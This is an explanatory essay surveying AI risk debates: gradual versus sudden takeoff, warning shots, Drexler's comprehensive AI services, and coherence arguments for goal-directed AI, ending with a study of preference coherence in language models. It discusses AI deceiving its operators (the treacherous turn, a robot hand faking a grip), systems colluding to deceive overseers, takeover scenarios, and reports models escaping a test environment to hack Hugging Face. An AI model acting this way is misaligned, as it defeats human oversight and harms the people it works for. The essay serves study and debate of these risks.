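Garfinkel expected gradual progress to make people safer in several ways. First, they could see problems coming, because computers don't suddenly become 10,000 times faster, although a breakthrough like a mathematical proof can happen on any day. He admitted that foresight had not solved climate change, but he thought the world was much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. Second, people would have time for trial and error, adjusting safety methods that worked on crude systems as the systems improved. Third, they could use earlier AI to test and monitor later AI.

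In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the study of discontinuities, disputed the idea that gradual progress would also stop any one project from getting far enough ahead to take over the world. He reasoned that the same lead gives a larger advantage when technology moves faster. For much of history, a thirty-year lead was not enough to conquer everybody else, but during the industrial revolution it plausibly was. If AI made innovation ten to a hundred times faster again, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough, and leads of that length are common.

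He later found a mistake in this. A leading AI project would get most of its new ideas from public research, which speeds up its rivals too, so its lead in time would shrink. This differs from two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart, which stay three seconds apart even though the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Kokotajlo still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did, say, 30% of the relevant research, or if it captured a government instead of having to fight one. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. So gradual progress makes a takeover by one actor harder but doesn't rule it out.

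### Would small deceptions come first?

The treacherous turn is the obvious objection to learning by trial and error, since a deceptive AI would avoid giving any warning. Garfinkel replied that if training tends to produce deceptive systems, and millions of systems are in use, some of them will lie badly and get caught. Children, for example, lie often and are often caught, probably because lying well takes practice. He also cited an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grip an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was gripping.

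Yudkowsky thought this kind of evidence would stop appearing. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would realise that it was likely to get caught, and would not misbehave until it could hide everything. Its operators would be pleased to see it avoiding bad behaviour. The robot hand is a weak counterexample, because its deception was not deliberate.

Garfinkel also hoped that developers would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing in confusing ways, and would use the time to look for solutions. But Yudkowsky thought that even operators who recognised the warning and stopped to fix the system would fail to align it, and that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead.

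Garfinkel's argument depends on people still being able to detect deception as systems get better at it, and smooth progress alone doesn't guarantee that. He suggested that people might have new AI tools for exposing deception by then, but he considered this one of his less robust points.

### Would anyone heed a warning shot?

A warning shot is an AI failure serious enough for people to notice but small enough for them to survive and correct. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that there would be many. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. A million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might be enough for a project on which the same hours from six-year-olds would be useless. If AI ability moved through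 that range over a weekend, nobody would get a warning. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument and was considering changing his estimates to reflect it. But Soares acknowledged that his view might come from expecting rapid gains in capability, so his argument mostly restates his disagreement with people who expect gradual progress.

His other argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were wasting the coronavirus pandemic, a warning about biological risks that cost ten trillion dollars. He saw little chance that governments would restrain a hugely profitable AI industry if they couldn't even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, when only a handful of academics supported that research. He also predicted that developers who caught an AI planning to kill everyone would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing,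 which would remove only the visible signs.

Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were much smaller disasters and still provoked a severe public reaction to nuclear power. He also expected people to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, and he thought the image of a single "big red deploy button" was misleading. If a rogue AI killed fifty million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might provoke such a response, but he didn't expect an AI to be capable of killing that many people but no more.

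## Would advanced AI be one agent or many separate services?

The "brain in a box" of the classic scenario arrives suddenly, and it is a single system with all of a person's abilities. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone would need to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a future in which AI systems together can do any task better than people can, but each system does a limited job. He called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He expected CAIS to come before any all-purpose agent and to remove most of the practical reasons for building one.

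### Intelligence as the ability to do tasks

Drexler thought that people picture AI as a mind because human minds are the only advanced intelligence they know. Even the "rational agent" of AI theory, which has no human feelings, began as an idealised human decision-maker. He proposed looking at what AI systems do, which is to perform tasks for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or steering a car. He called these tasks services. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), used a tighter definition, in which a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

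Drexler's main example is translation. A system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate every book well, but its task ends once it has translated the current sentence. More knowledge improves the translation without giving the system goals about what happens afterward.

He also pointed out that "intelligence" can mean learning quickly, as in a child, or doing something well, as in an expert. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system and then releasing a fixed version of it. A system could therefore be very good at its job without ever changing itself.

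### How limited systems could do everything

In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine improves itself, but Drexler expected AI to improve AI without any one system working on itself. AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too. Each task it takes over speeds up the others, so progress could still become explosively fast. Peter McCluskey, in his review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), noticed that Drexler had made a similar change in his work on nanotechnology, where he replaced tiny robots that copy themselves with tiny factories that do not.

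Drexler thought AI could progress quickly without forcing people to give up control. A better training method has no effect on the world until someone builds a product with it, so AI could search for such methods with little supervision. Products need more human guidance, but that guidance is part of making something customers want.

To explain how limited systems could add up to general ability, Drexler imagined a map on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the map, like a tile. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a slower service that needs more resources trains a new system to fill it. Other services do the AI research that this training relies on. The collection can then learn to do anything, though no single system in it has to. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that comprehensiveness plays the role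 in CAIS that generality plays in AGI.

### Which steps of the argument does this deny?

Drexler's main target was step 3, the single goal-directed agent, but he also weakened the later steps. He accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and used it against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence. Drexler noted that Bostrom's argument for power-seeking applies to agents whose goals concern the future. A system with no goal beyond translating the present sentence gains nothing by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

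Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that even the small goal of playing the best possible chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler answered that real tasks have deadlines and budgets. Training a system hard for such a task removes whatever doesn't help with it, so optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is persuasive for a program that has one minute to choose a move, but much less so for one rewarded for winning as many games as possible over ten years. It therefore depends heavily on developers keeping tasks short.

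Drexler also argued that a collection of goal-directed services need not itself be a goal-directed agent. Even if coherence arguments show that each service maximises some utility function, there is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one. Rational agents often produce results they would all prefer to avoid. A client can have one service check another's work, which would be impossible if they were a single agent. An AI that tried to take over would also face people who already had equally capable services.

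He left many dangers in place:

- People could use AI services to build the all-purpose agent that he thought unnecessary. He expected somebody to do so unless others actively prevented it.
- Criminals and hostile governments could use the services too.
- AI could harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games do.
- New services could threaten jobs, privacy and military security even if nobody meant any harm.
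- Services could interact in ways that add up to agent-like behaviour nobody designed.

Drexler thought agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be a particularly difficult problem. In his preface he concluded that what AI systems might choose to do was relatively tractable, and that the harder question was what people might choose to do with them. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai complained that Drexler had given only three short paragraphs to the ways AI could make human judgement worse. Shah suggested building services to point out people's blind spots and assess how disruptive a new technology would be. Wei Dai doubted that narrow systems could learn this from the little data available, and worried that the services most important for safety would arrive after the dangerous ones. Shah agreed that this could happen.

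### Planning a city

Drexler worked out his approach in detail for engineering design. Applied to planning a city, it might go like this:

1. A mayor describes what she wants. An interface service asks questions and turns her answers into a specification, with a budget and limits on traffic and flooding.
2. Several proposing services produce rival plans.
3. Predicting services simulate the traffic, floods and costs under each plan, and estimate what residents would object to.
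4. Criticising services, which developers have trained separately, look for faults in the plans and the predictions.
5. The mayor sees a few plans with their costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one or asks for changes.

None of these services has the task of making the city flourish. The plan may cover fifty years, but the service that proposes it finishes its task when it delivers the plan.

The proposing service could acquire a long-term goal from the way developers train it. If they rewarded it for how real cities turned out decades later, it would have a reason to influence elections and budgets along the way. Drexler would instead reward it for how well a plan would work if the mayor adopted it, which gives it no reason to get the plan adopted. If developers rewarded it for getting its plans accepted, it would learn to flatter or mislead the mayor. Drexler admitted that competition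 between suppliers might favour appealing advice anyway.

The mayor could also put a permanent AI system in charge, with orders to keep the city thriving. Drexler thought people in her position would have little reason to do this. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and someone in a hurry can choose from a short list by instinct. People can also approve rapid responses in advance, as American planners have done with a nuclear strategy that they have revised over decades and that allows for an immediate counterstrike.

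In the same comments, Wei Dai asked what would stop a bounded service from producing a dangerous plan. Someone might ask for a plan to cure cancer and get one that involved deceiving anybody who might interfere, or even causing human extinction. The planning service would have no long-term goal of its own, but carrying out the plan would still do the damage. Shah conceded that the danger would now be in the plan. He felt it would be easier to deal with there, but couldn't really say why. In the city example, safety therefore depends on the criticising services and the mayor, who has to judge plans from systems far better at planning than she is.

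### Would a single system work better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

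One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his comments. He couldn't see how an idea-understanding service and an essay-writing service would share that work. Drexler had argued that companies already do what no individual could by dividing up the work, and that AI can learn to divide work too. In one translation network, a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to small "expert" networks, which specialised during training without anyone assigning their roles.

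That example probably supports Ngo's view more than Drexler's. Ngo didn't object to AI with parts, but he expected the most effective parts to be ones that training produced and people didn't understand. Drexler's safeguards require each service to have a known task. Ngo wrote that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and together they could be as dangerous as any other agent.

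Shah based this objection on the recent history of machine learning. Researchers had repeatedly found that training one network to do a whole job, from raw input to finished output, worked better than combining parts that people had designed. This had happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah therefore expected a single agent to outperform separate services at most tasks once somebody could build it, but expected services to come first because they need less computing power.

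Drexler doubted that this kind of training would extend to everything. He asked what it would mean to train one system to converse wittily, drive a car and do AI research. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so he thought it should draw on a separate model of human behaviour. This is a good argument for using knowledge from one task in another, but a single system trained on both tasks could also do that.

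Garfinkel's smooth expansion falls between one agent and many specialised systems, because in his interview with Lempel and colleagues he treated generality as a matter of degree. That also makes it harder to decide where developers should stop, and Drexler himself wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### The economic pull towards agents

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then join the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats. This weakens Drexler's claim that leaders will keep their authority, since that depends on shareholders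 and competitors as well as on what the leaders want.

Drexler wanted people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into smaller goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey worried that the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with giving the whole job to an agent. He hadn't found a realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he called the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

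Drexler's critics claimed that some tasks come in large lumps that are inefficient to break up. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, compared this to a familiar question in economics about companies. A company tends to make a thing itself when the work needs close coordination or when a contract for it is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, but Hanson wrote that most scholars today don't think firms would become that large even without regulation. He thought people worried about AI were making a similar mistake, and that anyone who feared large AI suppliers should start with the taxes and regulations that favour large firms.

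The comparison is useful because it turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one about costs. But firms have always consisted of people, who learn slowly and can't copy their skills into one another. Ngo thought services would merge partly because they would need many of the same abilities and partly because people slow them down, and the history of companies provides little evidence about either reason.

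### Could linked services become an agent?

Someone or something has to choose which services to use for a new task. Ngo thought this would require an overseer that understood the world broadly and could follow complicated plans for a long time. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. The disagreement would then again be about whether divided systems can compete.

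Drexler accepted that a network of services might show some of the tendencies Bostrom described. The world economy already acquires resources and improves its technology, though nobody runs it and it has no will of its own. He thought it was a mistake to treat such tendencies as the plan of a single agent. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because the gradual catastrophe Christiano described doesn't require a single agent.

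People could also deliberately join services together into an agent. Drexler hoped they would first have time to use superhuman services to build defences against rogue agents. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked where this time would come from, since someone could assemble an agent as soon as the parts existed. Shah suggested that such an agent might be little more capable than the services already in use. Wei Dai replied that Drexler would then have had no need to propose special defences. Shah also thought long-term planning might be unusually hard to build, because existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods. He admitted that he didn't really know why he found this convincing.

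Ngo thought safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first, because he expected the agents to eventually overtake the services and be more dangerous. He was less confident about this. Work on a larger risk can do more good even if it reduces that risk by a smaller proportion. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the four and a half removed by reducing a 5% risk by nine tenths.

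### What developers built

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it difficult to imagine one system that could generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Developers then trained networks on enormous amounts of text, and a single network could translate, write programs and answer legal questions. These general models became the base for most new AI products, so Shah and Ngo were closer to the truth on this point than Drexler.

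By 2026 the models also work as agents, alone and in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This roughly fits the incentive Ngo described, since an agent is more useful when nobody has to approve each step.

Other parts of Drexler's account have proved more accurate. Users still give most agents tasks that end, and developers still release their models as fixed versions. AI has gradually taken over parts of AI research, with people directing much of the work, and no single system has rewritten itself into a superintelligence.

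Drexler (2023), in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, concluded that his abstract model "fits today's reality quite well", although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The model fits partly because the word "service" can cover so much. An agent that manages a company provides a service whether it does so for an afternoon or for ten years. Ngo had warned in 2019 that the word might become too fuzzy to be useful once AI was much more powerful. Drexler's more definite forecast, that broad ability would come from combining narrow systems, has mostly failed.

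### Do many systems keep one another honest?

General models also affect Drexler's main safeguard, which relies on critics that differ from the systems they check. In the city example, one model could now write the plan, predict its effects and criticise it, with only a change of instructions. Drexler argued that it would be hard for AI systems to deceive people together if there were many of them, with different training and opposing tasks, and any one could expose the rest. It would also help if they kept no memory from one problem to the next and couldn't see most of what the others did. He thought designers would want most of these features anyway, because varied critics improve the answers.

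One worry is that superintelligent systems could jointly deceive people without communicating, because each would infer that others like it existed and predict what they would do. Drexler replied that systems this capable would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of judging or competing with them, so they would see that joint deception was risky or impossible.

This reply depends on the systems being different. Drexler lists similarity between systems, such as a shared history, among the conditions that make collusion easier, and copies of one general model are similar in this way. He also lists repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and agents that share their work in a team may come close to meeting that condition. Developers who want independent checks may therefore have to deliberately make their systems different, whereas Drexler expected ordinary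 good design to produce the differences.

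## Does intelligence imply the pursuit of goals?

Drexler thought people would have little need for an AI with open-ended goals. According to an older argument, which AI safety researchers call the coherence argument, they may get one anyway, because any sufficiently intelligent system will behave as though it had goals. A system that makes inconsistent choices needlessly gives up things it values, which a very intelligent system would not do, and one that chooses consistently is a utility maximiser. If the argument is sound, the goal-directed agent in step 3 of the basic case follows almost entirely from mathematics, and what developers set out to build hardly matters.

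### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky has used the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who will pay a cent to swap her pizza for one she likes better. She starts with an onion pizza and a dollar.

1. She prefers mushrooms to onions, so she pays a cent to swap. She now has a mushroom pizza and 99 cents.
2. She prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so she pays another cent. She has a pineapple pizza and 98 cents.
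3. She prefers onions to pineapple, so she pays a third cent. She has the onion pizza she started with and 97 cents.

After 33 rounds she has an onion pizza and one cent. Philosophers call this a money pump. She liked every swap when she made it, but she has lost 99 cents and gained nothing.

A diner who can rank the toppings from best to worst is safe from this pump, because a ranking has no loops. Choices that involve risk are harder to deal with. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms:

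- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The diner breaks this condition.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough.

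An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is some way to give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a lottery L gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

U(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Rohin Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Recording an agent's choice between every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 entries. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the 500 outcomes is enough. Adding lotteries over these outcomes makes the number of possible choices infinite, but if the agent meets the four conditions, 500 numbers are still enough to describe them all. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are. It has nothing to do with losing money, and it doesn't establish that any real agent meets the conditions,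 which people often don't. In the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, many people insist on answers that violate independence.

Writers applied this to AI by adding that if people could see a superintelligent system wasting money, the system could see it too and stop. It would therefore look to people like a utility maximiser, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting such an agent to seek power would apply to it.

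### A utility function for anything

Shah replied in his *Value Learning* essays of 2018 that looking like a utility maximiser tells us nothing, because everything looks like one. Take any system and write down its policy, which is a complete account of what it would do in every situation. A situation here is the whole history, h, of what has happened so far. Then define the utility of taking action a after history h:

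- U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h
- U(h, a) = 0 if it does not

Over a hundred steps the system scores 100, and a system that departs from the policy even once scores 99 or less. So the system maximises U, whatever it does. A researcher who had published an earlier version of this construction pointed out a small flaw. If some action would end the run early, a system could gain by departing from the policy once to keep the run going. Keeping U at 0 after the first departure fixes this. Shah had assumed that the run never ends, in which case either version works.

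A robot could take its movements from a random number generator and twitch on the floor, with the utility function U assigning a point to every twitch. The robot doesn't gather resources to protect its future twitching, and if it breaks, U rewards breaking at that moment. It is a perfect utility maximiser and no danger to anyone. The same is true of a program that always picks the option labelled "A".

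The construction works because U ranks whole histories. Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but illustrated this point well. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home is back where she started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The diner could similarly claim to enjoy swapping pizzas, unless her preferences were only about which pizza she ended up with. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be about the state of the world at a single moment.

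The danger therefore depends on a further assumption about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. Shah found the same gap in the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A function that assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, is slightly wrong and nearly harmless. The claim is more plausible for functions that are wrong about some broad concept, but those are a very particular group. However, Shah expected a system that contained an explicit utility function and maximised it to act in a goal-directed way, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple.

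Shah argued that even a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot. But that is a fact about the people who build AI, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without relying on such facts.

Ronny Fernandez tried to supply the missing assumption in a comment on *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah's main essay on the subject. He accepted the argument as technically sound, but proposed that behaviour is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it uses goals to do so. The twitching robot fails this test, since a description of its "goal" is as long as a list of its twitches. Shah replied that he had already considered and rejected this definition. Researchers still have no agreed measure. Rajcic and Søgaard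 (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examined attempts to infer goals from behaviour and to find them inside a model, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Reasons that need no theorem

Shah still thought that superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, mainly for economic reasons. But he wrote in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that this was "not set in stone", as it would be if it followed from coherence, so people could look for alternatives. One alternative was a system with common sense that carries out requests in ordinary language, which is close to what companies later sold as AI assistants. In a companion essay he weighed several reasons for expecting goals:

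- *Demand.* People have goals and want help with them. If an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the efficient arrangement is to leave most decisions to it. But the user could still set a new task every morning and have the AI plan only until the evening. Shah didn't think this would necessarily be safe, but it would be useful without giving the AI a long-term goal.
- *New solutions.* A system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find ones that people have missed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became famous for a 37th move that human experts had not expected. Shah knew of few other methods that let AI surpass people.
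- *Reinforcement learning.* The stated aim is a system that gets as much reward as possible. In 2018, however, such systems mostly repeated what had worked before, and they aimed only at the reward within one training episode. To train a chief executive this way, developers would have to run many complete careers.
- *Precedent.* People are intelligent and have goals. Shah called this a sample of one, or slightly more if octopuses count.

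The first reason is the strongest, and Ngo relied on it when he argued that companies would remove people from the process. The third has changed most since 2018. Shah later said that when he wrote the essays, he hadn't expected deep reinforcement learning alone to produce AGI. He came to think this was more likely, so he expected powerful systems to be more goal-directed.

In a 2026 comment attacking Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement learning would suppress the strange preferences over histories that Shah had imagined, because training that grades later outcomes penalizes any strategy that runs in circles. He thought this explained why two OpenAI models had been coherent enough to break out of a test environment and hack the AI platform Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). Another reader replied that the full argument makes two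 claims, that the AI cares about outcomes and that a very competent AI that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Yudkowsky had given a good reason to believe the first claim, the reader said, but Shah's complaint was precisely that this claim needed a reason. The reader seems to be right, because Yudkowsky's evidence is about how companies train AI and does not depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

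### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepted Shah's construction, which showed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thought his test was too strict. Coherence only has to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others to matter for the future.

Grace also distinguished between looking coherent and being coherent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a creature twitching on the ground. But if the creature is twitching because its urges conflict, and it can notice and fix the conflict, it has a reason to change even though its behavior fits that function. She compared this to two couples in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

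In a more practical example, an AI assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes she can't attend. If the assistant wants her to have a good membership and to keep her money, its choices work against those goals, though it may have wanted exactly that sequence of deals.

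Grace described three ways such an assistant might become more coherent. It might revise its own preferences, its makers or its training might correct them, or it might lose out to more coherent rivals. Readers of Shah's essay later argued about the third. One imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who care only about making the prices show funny numbers and pass up easy profits. Another replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money and that players who wanted profits would then dominate the trading.

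A system could become more coherent and still be content just to twitch. Grace thought this unlikely, because a system that reforms itself will probably end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort, much as a company gets further with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse each other's policies. On average, then, more coherent systems should push harder towards whatever they favour.

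Grace did not conclude that advanced AI would be goal-directed. Nobody knew how strong the pressure towards coherence was, and it had not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also had no obvious effect on a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published two weeks later, similarly reported some pressure towards coherence but no logical link between coherence and goals.

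When Shah and Grace discussed her essay, they disagreed much less than the titles of their essays suggest. Shah said that the argument works if you start with an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but that this starting point already assumes the goals the argument is meant to prove. He doubted the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Grace pictured a scale of goal-directedness with a force that pulls systems upwards but probably disappears at the very bottom. On this shared view, coherence might strengthen goals that an AI already has, but the first goals have to come from its design or training. Ngo had started by then to describe agency as a set of abilities that a system can have to different degrees, which is closer to Grace's scale than to a theorem.

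### How much agency do customers want?

In 2022 Grace pointed out that demand, training and coherence may each favour a different kind of goal-directedness. The basic case needs a strong kind. Nearly any goal gives a strict utility maximiser a reason to control everything. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could agree on red cubes, but they will compete for energy if either project might fail without enough of it.

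Grace used the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Strictly speaking, every real agent is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation requires more computation than any physical system can perform. She imagined a scale that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. The scale ends with a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a vast mining empire.

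A "weak pseudo-agent" is less like a utility maximiser than a person is. Grace imagined a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so and might fail in an unfamiliar house. None of its reflexes would lead it to think about its own preferences, so it would be under no pressure to make them coherent.

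Grace thought such systems might be good enough for most customers. People want to give a machine an objective and have it work out the details, which favours agency, but they also want to avoid unpleasant surprises. If a utility maximiser with a slightly wrong goal could ruin the world, a weaker system of the same kind would probably cause smaller problems that its owner would notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She therefore expected the market to settle on a moderate amount of agency, though probably more than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the customer.

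Her other example weakens her own argument of the year before. An agent has these preferences:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are now:

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

An agent that tries to correct its circular preferences may only change which options it ranks as equal, leaving its preferences exactly as circular as before. Grace guessed that useless corrections like this are rarer than useful ones, but she didn't know. The pressure toward coherent goals is therefore of unknown strength and may not always make a system more coherent, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster.

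Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, tried to argue for AI risk without settling this question. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and did not rely on utility maximisation. They argued that the risk depends on how hard the objective is. A weak pseudo-agent can safely drive a car across town. But a system that reliably does something nobody has yet managed must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it, and they thought most new ways would include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expected people to keep setting harder objectives. Some are hard in themselves, such as preventing all disease, and others become hard through competition, such as winning an election against a party whose own AI is brilliant at placing advertisements.

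This is a better argument than the one from coherence. It also covers Drexler's planning services, because Jenner and Treutlein applied their definition to a person and an AI working together. But a new way to win can be harmless, as AlphaGo's 37th move was. Novelty becomes dangerous when the system can act on the wider world and some of the useful steps are harmful. Jenner and Treutlein admitted that their view of which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous rested on "fuzzy intuitions".

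A system may also do damage that isn't part of any goal it has. Readers of Shah's essay discussed whether a chess program would ever learn to shut down other programs to free up computing power, and one of them described how it could. If the chess program happened to use up the computer's memory early in a game, the operating system might close another program, leaving more memory for the chess program. It would then play better and receive a reward, and training would strengthen the behavior, even though nothing in the chess program would represent the existence of other programs.

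### Do coherence theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in 2023. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which were supposed to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book results involve guaranteed losses, but they are about an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem deals with inferior strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

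That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about how an agent behaves. Thornley focused on completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. But she may still prefer neither. Thornley called this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps is not an expected utility maximiser.

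Someone could try to money-pump her with two trades. She starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since she has no preference between them. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. But her preferences didn't force her to make both swaps. She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than something she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone. Thornley showed that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, the rule protects her from every money pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference.

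The rule doesn't help the pizza diner. Once she has swapped her onion pizza for mushrooms, she could follow it only by refusing pineapple, which she prefers to mushrooms. So circular preferences still leave an agent open to money pumps. But avoiding circular preferences is much less demanding than maximising expected utility, and the standard money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

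Thornley's claim that some sensible agents are not utility maximisers is compatible with Shah's claim that everything is one, because they mean different things by "outcomes". Shah's outcomes are whole histories, and on that definition every agent fits the theory, so the theory predicts nothing. If outcomes are instead ordinary things such as eggs and albums, as in Thornley's case, the theory does make predictions, but a competent agent can have preferences that don't fit it.

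### How coherent are language models?

Researchers have since measured coherence in real systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed language models pairs of these descriptions, asked which event they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The study covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

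The researchers then looked for circles among random sets of three events. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time. For the largest models the figure was below 1%, and it fell steeply as models grew. Larger models also gave firmer answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility model in which each event x has an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ. The chance that a language model prefers x to y is then

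P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability, equal to one half when the two averages are the same. This fitted larger models' answers better, and the researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense.

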